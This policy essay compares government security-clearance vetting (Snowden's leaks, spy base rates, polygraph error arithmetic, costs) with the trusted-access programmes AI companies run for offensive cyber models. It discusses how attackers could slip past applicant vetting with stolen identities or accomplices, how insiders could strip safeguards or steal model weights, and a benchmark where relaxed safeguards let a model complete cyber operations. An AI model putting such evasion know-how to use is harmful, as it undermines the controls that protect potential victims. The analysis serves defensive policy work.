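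The NSA recorded activity on its networks, but the records did not lead to Snowden's detection. Moving large numbers of files between servers was part of his job, so his copying did not trigger alerts for unusual traffic. When a fellow administrator asked about the amount of space his personal drive took up, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. His workstation, a mix of old and new equipment, let him take files off the network in a way the NSA did not know about.

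In late March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in a job that gave him access to more documents but not the kind of workstation he had in his previous job. He returned after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away, to remove files. According to the committee, he had no work reason to go there.

The committee argued that fairly simple measures would have sharply reduced the number of files Snowden could take, or stopped him altogether. It listed automatic detection of bulk downloading, disabled disc and USB drives for staff who did not need them, and a rule that two people must approve any transfer to removable media. The committee is probably right about the reduction, though the right measures are easier to identify in hindsight. It may be too optimistic about stopping him. As of August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of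 one per cent of the documents, so a much smaller number could still have supplied most of the stories.

The NSA was slow to make the fixes on its own list. Some simple ones were unfinished a year after the first disclosures, and four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with administrator privileges, and had not fully introduced technology to oversee them. Some of the delay may be because two-person rules take up staff time and administrators need broad powers when something breaks at night. But Teixeira's case suggests that the wider government had still not learned the lesson seven years later.

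Alexis did not need a clearance at all for his Navy work, but having one helped him get a job with a contractor that serviced classified systems. *Security From Within*, the independent review that the Defense Secretary ordered, concluded that the Pentagon gave out far too many Secret clearances. On the morning of the shooting, Alexis entered the building with a valid pass, according to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting*. *Security From Within* described him as "investigated, adjudicated and credentialed" to be there. If the Navy had never cleared him, his next employer would have had to request a new investigation, which might have found the trouble he got into after the first one.

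More vetting would have been an expensive and unreliable way to stop Snowden and Teixeira, because investigators would have had to predict which technicians would abuse their access. None of the technicians needed all of that access, and removing the excess would have worked even for those whom investigators had misjudged.

The equivalent in a trusted access programme would be a customer that asks for help with one task, such as checking its own software for flaws, and receives every restricted capability the model has. Some customers will also share one account among a team, which gives unvetted employees the same kind of access that Snowden got with his colleagues' passwords. Individual logins, each limited to certain tasks, would help.

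Monitoring AI users has the same weakness that Snowden found at the NSA. An alarm set for the general public would go off constantly during a penetration tester's ordinary work, and one set for testers might miss a real attack unless the AI company also had a list of agreed targets.

AI companies also have administrators, and some of their engineers can presumably run a model without its refusals and safeguards, or access the files that make up the model. An insider who copied those files would do more lasting damage than a dishonest customer, because the company could not cut off access to a stolen copy. Requiring two people to approve copying the files off the company's network, as the committee wanted the NSA to do for classified files, would be a sensible precaution however carefully the company had vetted its staff.

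## How well can vetting pick out the few who will misuse access?

Nobody knows how many spies clearance vetting has kept out. The file of a refused applicant who would have become a spy looks much like the file of one who would have kept every secret. To find out, a government would have to give secrets to unvetted people and count how many passed them on, which no government will do. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from vetting's failures, the people who were cleared and later caught spying.

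Denial and revocation rates don't solve this problem, because they count only how often adjudicators say no. An agency that denied 2 per cent of its applicants might be stopping dangerous people or turning away harmless ones with bad credit, and the rate would leave out anyone who decided not to apply. A spy can also lose access without being recognised as one. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later a reinvestigation found that he was in debt, and he lost his access. His revocation would be counted as a financial case, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998, according to *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002).

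Opinion surveys have the same weakness, because respondents cannot know how many spies they avoided hiring. GAO asked 45 agencies whether the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reforms had helped them manage risk when bringing in new staff, and about 51 per cent said yes. Among contractors, an estimated 22 per cent saw an improvement and 45 per cent saw no change.

### When known spies turned

The Defense Department has had a research centre on personnel security since 1986, when it set one up in response to a series of espionage cases. Herbig and Wiskoff's study for the centre covers 150 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) extended the work through 2015 and covers 209 people.

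Both studies rely on public sources, so they leave out spies who were never caught, and there may be many of them. According to *Be Aware*, an article on a military news site, about half of the Americans with clearances who were arrested for espionage came to light through a defector or a source inside the foreign service they were working for. Those who spied for a service without such leaks were less likely to be caught and appear in the data.

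Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, though they gave no exact count. Herbig's figures also suggest this. Of the 209 people she studied, 138 held a clearance when they began their offenses, so they had already passed vetting. Another 12 had lost their access and used what they remembered or had kept. Most of the others never needed a clearance of their own: 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and 16 passed on unclassified information.

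The share without a clearance rose from 18 per cent among people who began committing espionage before 1980 to 43 per cent among those who began from 1990 onwards. Part of the rise probably reflects a broader definition of espionage, since the later cases include more people who broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents.

A few people already intended to spy when they sought access. Ana Montes trained with Cuban intelligence in 1985 and went on to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Cuban intelligence told Walter Kendall Myers to look for a job with classified access, and he found one at the State Department. James Clark had been part of a spy ring for ten years when he lied about his political past on a clearance application in 1986, and he got the clearance. All three used their own names. Their cases suggest that vetting can miss intent that already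 exists when someone applies, though a database of spies leaves out anyone vetting stopped.

Repeating the investigation did not reliably help either. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the government vetted at least six people while they were spying. One of them, James Hall, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling documents, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about where the money came from. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that a background investigation assesses whether someone is reliable in general, while catching a spy is a counterintelligence job with different questions and methods.

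### What came before the turn

In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer, a researcher at the Defense Security Service, gives four conditions for this kind of betrayal. The person must have an opportunity and a motive and must overcome inhibitions such as loyalty and fear of arrest, and something must trigger the betrayal. Most people with access to secrets have the opportunity, and many have a motive such as money. Heuer thinks betrayal is rare because inhibitions usually prevent it.

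Herbig describes a problem that grows over some months into a crisis, after which a smaller event, such as one more lawyer's bill in a divorce, makes spying seem the only way out. Of the 209 people in her data, 33 per cent were reportedly having trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. Marital problems and extramarital affairs each appear in 10 per cent of cases. There is much less evidence of specific triggers. An immediate financial crisis appears in 16 cases and a conflict, at work or elsewhere, in another 16. She took these details mostly from published accounts written after the events, whose writers may have looked for a crisis to explain the crime.

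Money may also be a weaker clue to spying than it was. It was a motive for 45 per cent of people who began spying in the 1980s but 28 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later, and 68 per cent of the later group were not paid. Financial checks would find no unexplained wealth in those cases, although they might still find debts.

The warning signs of espionage are also common among people who never spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of their 150 spies had shown at least one problem that the adjudicative guidelines cover. Debt had made 39 per cent willing to sell information, and 27 per cent had used illegal drugs. Only 7 per cent had reportedly committed crimes against people or property, which suggests that criminal records would be a poor way for a company to vet users. A life crisis preceded the espionage by a short time in 27 per cent of cases, but Herbig and Wiskoff note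 that most people have ups and downs of that kind in any eight-month period.

If only 5 per cent of the 4.2 million people eligible for access in 2019 had a similar problem, that would be about 210,000 people. Herbig's data contain 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or fewer than two a year. Even if the true number were ten times higher, nearly everyone with a warning sign would be innocent.

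### The arithmetic of rare spies

The base rate is the share of a screened group who are what the screening looks for. When it is very low, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test are innocent (false positives). The best-known illustration for security vetting comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a scientific committee reviewed polygraph screening at the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying.

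The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners treat fairly mild reactions as a failure, the test catches 8 of the spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, about 16 per cent of them. Only one in 201 of the people who fail is a spy. If examiners fail only the most suspicious results, they fail just 39 loyal employees, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. This second threshold still classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, because nearly all of them are loyal.

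The same error rates can be applied to a trusted access programme. Suppose 100,000 people apply to an AI company and 50 of them want to attack someone. These two numbers are invented, since no reliable count of malicious applicants seems to be public.

| Group | Threshold | Malicious people caught | Malicious people missed | Innocent people flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
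| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 21 |
| 100,000 AI applicants, 50 malicious | Sensitive | 40 | 10 | 15,988 | 1 in 401 |
| 100,000 AI applicants, 50 malicious | Strict | 10 | 40 | 390 | 1 in 40 |

With the sensitive threshold, the AI company would flag about 16,000 innocent people to catch 40 attackers. If it refused everyone it flagged, many network defenders would lose a tool they needed. Reviewing the cases by hand, at an hour each, would occupy about eight people for a year. With the strict threshold, the company could review all 400 flagged applicants in a few weeks, but it would already have approved 40 attackers.

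The committee thought real polygraph screening would do worse than its example. It found 57 studies good enough to use, and all of them tested the polygraph on lies about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in a laboratory. Screening relies on vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever disclosed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy might also learn to control the responses the machine measures. The committee called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees. The Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

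An AI company would probably check identity documents and employers rather than heart rates, so its error rates could be much better or worse than these. A tool for breaking into computers may also attract a higher proportion of malicious applicants than a government job, which people want for many reasons. If 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants were malicious, the sensitive test would catch 4,000 of them and flag about 15,200 innocent people, so about one in five flagged applicants would be malicious. Screening would then look far more worthwhile, but 1,000 malicious applicants would still get through.

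### What a second check adds

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. According to the National Research Council, they screen only when the first test is far more accurate than a polygraph or when a better test is available for people who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the council's committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate. The committee thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening but found no serious study of how well that works.

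If the AI company gave its 16,028 flagged applicants a second check with the same error rates, and refused only those who failed both, it would refuse 32 attackers and about 2,560 innocent people. One in 81 of the people refused would be malicious, compared with one in 401 before, but 18 attackers would get in instead of 10.

The company could instead give everyone both checks and refuse anyone who failed either. That would stop 48 of the 50 attackers but turn away about 29,400 innocent applicants. With two mediocre checks, the company can therefore miss fewer attackers or refuse fewer innocent applicants, but not both.

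A better second check could come much closer. If the company telephoned every flagged applicant's employer, and the calls exposed 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly failed 1 per cent of the innocent, it would refuse 36 attackers and about 160 innocent people. Nearly one refusal in five would then be correct. Those rates are guesses, but a call to an employer is at least a plausible follow-up test, and the polygraph has none.

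All of these sums assume that the checks are independent, meaning that an attacker who passes one is no more likely to pass the other. In practice they may fail together. If someone has stolen a real engineer's identity, a document check and a database search may both confirm that the engineer exists and has no criminal record, so the second check adds almost nothing. A call to the engineer's employer is more independent, as long as the phone number does not come from the application.

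### Discouraging the wrong applicants

Defenders of vetting can reply that it does not need to catch people to be useful. Some unsuitable people will not apply if they know that an investigator will question their neighbours, and others will admit something they would otherwise have hidden. A government can also prosecute an applicant for lying on the questionnaire without proving espionage.

The committee accepted part of this argument. Based on field reports and indirect evidence, it thought polygraph screening probably had some use in deterring violations, prompting admissions and discouraging poor applicants. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. If officials believe it too, they may relax their other precautions.

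Deterrence would reduce the number of attackers who get in, but it would also mean that a smaller share of the people flagged are malicious. If the prospect of vetting put off 40 of the 50 attackers, a sensitive test would catch 8 of the remaining 10, and 2 would get in instead of 10. The company would still flag about 16,000 innocent people, and only one in 2,000 of those flagged would be malicious. Catching few attackers among applicants is therefore weak evidence that vetting is useless. It is no evidence that vetting deters anyone either, because a programme that attracted few attackers in the first place would produce the same figures.

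Vetting can also push people towards espionage. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, feared that his coming reinvestigation would reveal his debts and that he would lose his clearance and job, so he tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard after he failed a polygraph, and he took revenge by spying. Herbig and Wiskoff describe both men as turning to espionage partly because of what vetting had found or might find, though two cases are little evidence of whether vetting prevents more espionage than it causes.

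The prospect of vetting probably deters amateurs most, and many offenders are amateurs. In the 148 cases covered by Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, the authorities caught 26 per cent of offenders before they had done any damage and 47 per cent by the end of their first year. If malicious AI users are similar, a form that asks for a real name and employer might turn many of them away, perhaps to a model with no such form. It would have less effect on a criminal group that routinely buys stolen identities, because the threat of prosecution for a false answer means little to someone who signs with another person's name.

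### Insiders who turn and applicants who arrive with intent

Most known American spies were not spies when they first applied. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommended moving resources from initial vetting to continuing checks, since people change and the most damaging spies had usually held positions of trust for years. Continuous vetting follows similar reasoning.

An AI company that copied this advice could put too little effort into screening applicants. Some approved customers will decide to misuse their access only later, as some cleared people do, and so may some of the company's own staff. But a criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's network already has that intention when applying, and may have prepared a false identity. This makes the company's job easier than the government's in that it does not have to predict a change of heart years ahead, but harder in that the applicant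 has chosen which record the company will examine.

A background check can be no better than picking applicants at random if attackers use other people's identities. Suppose all 50 attackers apply as real security researchers with ordinary histories. The check would examine the researchers' histories, so it would flag the attackers at the same rate as innocent people, about 16 per cent. It would catch 8 of them instead of 40. The strict threshold would probably catch none.

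A company has to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be before it can learn anything from their records. Government investigators do this with fingerprints, interviews and conversations with people who have known the applicant for years. A company that meets its customers only online needs substitutes, such as a live video check against an identity document or a sign-in through an employer's own system. It could test these checks by paying people to apply with false papers and counting how many succeed. That would measure how often the checks catch at least one kind of attacker. Clearance agencies have never had a measured catch rate for spies.

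Detecting misuse quickly also matters more for AI access than for security clearances. A spy usually has to keep collecting documents to remain useful, and about a fifth of known cases lasted five years or longer. An AI user might need only an afternoon to obtain working attack code, so catching nearly half of offenders within a year, as the authorities did with known spies, would be a poor result for a trusted access programme.

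Attackers may also avoid applying by working through an approved user, much as 21 people in Herbig's data relied on an accomplice with access.

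## What does clearance vetting cost in time, money and privacy?

The investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs the government almost $6,000 per person, and the process takes about five months from questionnaire to decision. Nobody knows how many spies it keeps out, so nobody can calculate the cost of stopping each one. The cost per person and the delay are easier to measure, and they matter a great deal to an AI company that might have tens of thousands of customers to vet.

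### How long it takes

The Performance Accountability Council published these averages, in days, in its report for April to June 2026.

| Stage | High risk (includes Top Secret) | Moderate risk (includes Secret) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preliminary determination, April–June 2026 | 24 | 11 |
| Investigation, fastest 90 per cent of cases, April–June 2026 | 67 | 49 |
| Investigation, all cases, April–June 2026 | 82 | 57 |
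| Whole process, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January–March 2026 | 148 | 85 |

The total time runs from when an agency begins to collect the applicant's information until the adjudicator's decision reaches a database. In January to March the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations averaged 90 days, so roughly two of the five months went on the paperwork before the investigation and the decision after it. Some of that time is avoidable, because investigators reject about 3 per cent of requests for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to sort out.

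Agencies used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of investigations, a method Congress set in 2004. Starting with this report, the council counts every case. The change raised the average for high-risk cases from 67 days to 82, although investigations were getting faster by either measure. If the fastest nine-tenths average 67 days and all cases average 82, the slowest tenth must average roughly 217 days, or about seven months. The same calculation for moderate-risk cases gives about four months.

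Vetting has become faster. The fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases took 220 days from start to finish in July to September 2025, and 148 days in January to March 2026. The council's target is 75 days.

A shrinking backlog probably explains much of the improvement. Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told a House committee in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that the agency's inventory of initial investigations had fallen from just over 290,000 in September 2024 to about 100,000 in January 2026, the lowest ever. By the end of June it had risen to 121,000. The council attributes the rise to higher demand, including follow-up on continuous vetting alerts, and warns that investigations may slow again.

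The Performance Accountability Council's supplement to the same report lists an inventory of over 152,000 and investigation times of 60 and 40 days, without reconciling these figures with the main report. It also mentions a surge of requests from the military and from agencies hiring seasonal staff. Either way, the backlog is growing, and alerts are likely to keep adding to it. According to GAO, alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

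### What it costs

At the prices that took effect on 1 October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, which a Top Secret clearance requires. The Department of War pays $6,240 because its price includes adjudication. The High Tier investigation that will replace Tier 5 costs early customers $6,000. A Tier 3 investigation, for a Secret clearance, costs $455.

Most of the difference is the cost of people's time. On DCSA's list of separate items, a credit check costs $12 and a search of the FBI's investigation files costs $24. An investigator's interview with one person who knows the applicant costs $424, and an in-depth interview with the applicant costs $1,139. For a Secret investigation, DCSA adds $1,056 if something in the file calls for an interview and another $990 for enquiries abroad, which together would bring a $455 case to about $2,500.

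DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to Overbaugh. At that year's basic prices, the Top Secret cases would have cost about $765 million and the Secret cases about $177 million. By this estimate, Top Secret cases made up a quarter of these investigations and about four-fifths of their total cost.

Reform has not brought the price down much. A Tier 5 investigation cost $5,596 in fiscal 2018, fell to $4,435 in 2024 and then rose by a third in two years, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. Adjusted for inflation, it is still somewhat cheaper than in 2018.

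Continuous vetting costs $83.40 per person per year, or $94.80 for the Department of War, again including adjudication. One Tier 5 investigation costs as much as seventy years of continuous vetting. Continuous vetting costs so little because computers do most of the checking and only a minority of people ever produce an alert that needs an investigator.

The price of vetting doesn't include the harm that delay does to employers and applicants. The council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting. An AI company's applicants could give up on the process more easily than a government's, because a network defender told to wait five months can try a competitor's model.

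### The computer system that was due in 2019

The prices also don't reflect how hard the software has been to build. The Defense Department began work in 2016 on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), an IT system for most federal agencies and more than 13,000 outside organisations, and expected to finish it in 2019. DCSA took over the project in 2020 and promised the main functions by the end of fiscal 2023. It missed that date too, stopped development in early 2024 to rethink its approach, and now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

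The department spent $2.4 billion between fiscal 2017 and 2024 on NBIS and on keeping the old systems running, according to GAO. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031. Since the pause, DCSA has been modernising the old systems instead of replacing them outright, which may mean it now considers the original plan too ambitious.

GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA has not worked out which tasks would hold up the whole project if they slipped, or analysed the risk of delay across the programme. Its officials say such methods don't suit their short software development cycles. The record supports GAO's doubts, since the council has postponed at least 46 per cent of the NBIS milestones in its reform plan since April 2025. Overbaugh told the committee that earlier leaders, whom his superior had dismissed, gave accounts of progress that were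 "too rosy".

A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. An AI company would have a much easier job, with one set of rules, no old databases to merge, and customers who already have accounts on its servers. But the experience with NBIS suggests that a system should work for one group of users before it is designed for all of them, especially if several AI companies build a shared one.

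### What a file reveals, and who was in the files stolen in 2015

A full investigation file combines the questionnaire answers with the investigator's findings, so it puts in one place information that a person would normally spread among a bank, a doctor, the police and friends. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA executive calls the agency's process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting".

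Vetting also affects the privacy of people who did not apply. Applicants name former spouses, step-siblings, parents-in-law and foreign friends on the form, and these people may not know they are in it. Some are also checked. DCSA charges $41 for a check on a spouse or live-in partner, which includes a search of FBI files under that person's name. Interviews can add opinions and rumours about people who never get the chance to correct them.

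In 2015 two intrusions into OPM's computers compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million federal employees and contractors' staff, according to GAO. That is more than four times the number of people eligible for access to classified information at the time. Some of the others probably held jobs that involved no secrets, and many had presumably left the government years before, but OPM still had their files.

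The following year the President gave the Defense Department responsibility for the IT systems used in vetting, which led to NBIS. The systems it was meant to replace will remain in use until fiscal 2028, thirteen years after the theft. GAO has also recommended improvements to NBIS's own cybersecurity.

People whose vetting files are stolen can do little to protect themselves, because they can't change a brother's nationality or a past treatment for depression the way they can replace a bank card. The files record debts, affairs and relatives abroad to help vetters find people open to pressure, and a foreign intelligence service could use the same details to choose whom to recruit or blackmail.

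An AI company's records would also attract thieves. A list of approved users of an offensive cyber model would show attackers whose accounts to take over, even if it contained only names and email addresses. Regardless of what the law lets a private company collect, it would be safer to keep as little as possible. For example, the company could record the date someone passed an identity check without keeping the passport scan, but staff could not go back to the evidence if they later suspected a forgery.

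### Ten thousand users, or a hundred thousand

The table applies DCSA's prices and the council's times to the customers of an imaginary AI company. The company couldn't buy these checks, and commercial equivalents may cost more or less. The National Agency Check is a search of federal records without fieldwork.

| | Per person | 10,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 | $58.9 million | $589 million |
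| Tier 3 investigation | $455 | $4.55 million | $45.5 million |
| National Agency Check | $140 | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| Electronic fingerprint check | $18 | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| Continuous vetting, per year | $83.40 | $834,000 | $8.34 million |
| Total wait, full high-risk process | 148 days | 4,100 years | 40,500 years |
| Total wait, preliminary determination | 24 days | 660 years | 6,600 years |

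The waits overlap, so the totals measure the time defenders as a group would spend without the tool, not how long any one customer would wait. Investigators' capacity is a firmer limit, and DCSA has only just worked off its last backlog. An extra 10,000 Tier 5 cases would add 7 per cent to the number of Top Secret investigations the agency did in fiscal 2025, and 100,000 would add 70 per cent.

The price would also be out of proportion to what most customers pay. Someone who pays an AI company $20 a month would take more than 24 years to cover one Tier 5 investigation. Continuous vetting, at about $7 a month, would take a third of the fee. The loss of privacy would grow as well. If each of 100,000 applicants named twenty relatives, friends and former partners, the company would hold details of up to two million people who had never asked to use its model.

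A preliminary determination cuts the wait from 148 days to 24 for high-risk posts and from 85 days to 11 for moderate-risk posts. These comparisons are rough because agencies do not all measure preliminary determinations the same way. The process is faster because it leaves interviews until later and relies on a clean form, fingerprints and automated searches called High Yield Checks, which DCSA provides free.

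Checking identity is a small part of vetting and one of the cheapest. Automated adjudication helps at the end of the process, and the council says eVetting gets people to work weeks sooner. DCSA is also expanding interim Secret clearances that software can grant under fixed rules. None of this shortens the fieldwork, which accounts for most of the cost.

An AI company could therefore run a cheap check on everyone and use human investigators only for doubtful cases. Suppose it paid $140 for a records search on each of 100,000 applicants, flagged 16 per cent of them, as a sensitive test did in the earlier polygraph example, and paid $424 for one interview about each person flagged. The total would be about $21 million, less than 4 per cent of the cost of Tier 5 for all. But the company would not talk to former colleagues of applicants who looked fine on paper, as Snowden did. Tier 5 investigations,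 which include those conversations, would cost $589,000 for a hundred users with access to the most dangerous capabilities.

People can also keep early access without completing the vetting that should follow. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months for some White House staff. According to Homeland Security News Wire, citing a report by MS Now, one of his closest aides worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process, and declined several times to begin it. She has since received a clearance. It is unclear whether she held interim access. An AI company can easily avoid this problem by making provisional access expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

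### Using AI to speed up the checks

In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, said that AI could cut parts of vetting from months to hours (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). He described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a human. The council's averages do not yet show a comparable reduction for the whole process.

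In the Department of Defense's 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence Could Aid Future Background Investigators*, Nehmer said that AI could significantly shorten investigations and help prevent "a Snowden-like event" by monitoring bank records, police records and social media. Snowden's bank and police records would probably have shown nothing unusual. Nehmer also suggested that AI could notice signs of stress or depression, so that employers could offer counselling. Some staff might welcome that, but such monitoring would be far more intrusive than a search for arrests.

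The agency's current plan is more cautious. DCSA (2026) promises that "people will own every trust decision" and that AI will support adjudicators by sorting cases by risk and removing routine work. It aims to have at least ten AI pilot projects, not necessarily in vetting, in regular use by March 2027, with measurable savings in cost or time. It also intends to make virtual interviews the default, which should reduce investigators' travel with or without AI.

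Software used in vetting can make mistakes that a human adjudicator won't catch, even if the human makes the final decision. The adjudicator can notice and correct a false match with someone else's criminal record, but if the software misses a record that does belong to the applicant, the adjudicator sees a clean file and has no reason to look further. An AI company that used a model to read applications would have the same problem, and some applicants would be using models to write them. Rechecking a random sample by hand, as with an outside identity firm, would show how often the software missed something.

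## How do AI companies grant access to cyber capabilities, and could need-to-know narrow it?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity work and publish many of the rules. The companies check identity documents, company records and professional credentials, which is closer to a bank's checks than to a clearance investigation. Neither company says it interviews people who know the applicant. Approved customers still face limits on what they can do, some of which resemble need-to-know.

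### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised security tests and research into new flaws. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception.

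OpenAI requires an individual to be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. It uses the verification firm Persona to check a government ID, run know-your-customer (KYC) checks and review signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security work and the account it plans to use. It doesn't promise a review time, and its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

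Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also had to register a physical security key. The key holds a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password and can't leave the device. Snowden's colleagues could tell him their passwords, but sharing this kind of passkey means handing over the device. Users may keep a second passkey elsewhere, so a login doesn't prove that someone used the physical key. Users who switch off the required account protection can lose their approval and must verify their identity again to regain it.

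OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed the affected people from Blue and told them to apply again. It is unclear whether anyone unsuitable had gained access.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams.

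Anthropic merged the two on 6 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The merged programme has three tiers, shown in the table beside OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on defensive work, with some models | No fixed time |
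| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on authorised testing, with stronger models; the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | No fixed time |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Organisations with Daybreak Red | OpenAI's strongest cyber model | No fixed time |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
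| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | No target; US government takes part |

Anthropic's review times are targets from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An individual shows photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm must also show one piece of professional evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

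Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Such links are better evidence than the references Snowden chose for his own reinvestigation.

Organisations in the upper two tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic's published rules don't specify what the checks should cover. The employer therefore handles the part of the process closest to clearance vetting, and Anthropic seems to take the employer's word that it does so. Other conditions don't rely on trust. For example, the software turns off cyber access for a workspace whose login credentials break the programme's rules.

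Both companies still restrict what approved users can do. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. Its Red Team tier also blocks requests to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. OpenAI warns Daybreak users that it may still refuse a request or send it to a different model.

Anthropic compared its access tiers on a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations, which its Opus 5.5 model attempted five times each. On an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. That success rate of 68 per cent is almost the same as the model's 67.6 per cent with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models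 To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

On that test, the blocks did not slow a Red Team customer, leaving only vetting, contracts and monitoring to prevent misuse by a dishonest one. The benchmark is small, and Anthropic ran it itself. It also doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks honest defenders, which Anthropic admits still happens.

### A wide gate or a narrow one

OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who pass more checks. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said the company should not be the only judge of who gets its tools, and that cyber defence should not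 be just for the "Fortune 50" (Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Town councils and small hospitals face the same criminals as banks but have far fewer people to stop them.

Anthropic justified starting small by arguing that its partners' software protects everyone else. If a vendor fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without using the model. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, but routed high-risk cyber requests to a weaker model.

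Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The number comes from a survey of only some partners, who classified flaws in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Adding users would not necessarily speed up that work.

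The two companies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts individual researchers, and OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations it has approved separately. They still disagree about how much risk to take to help defenders outside the largest organisations. The answer depends largely on how long attackers will lack an equivalent model, because restricting access is most useful during that period and afterwards mainly inconveniences defenders. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have an equivalent model within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

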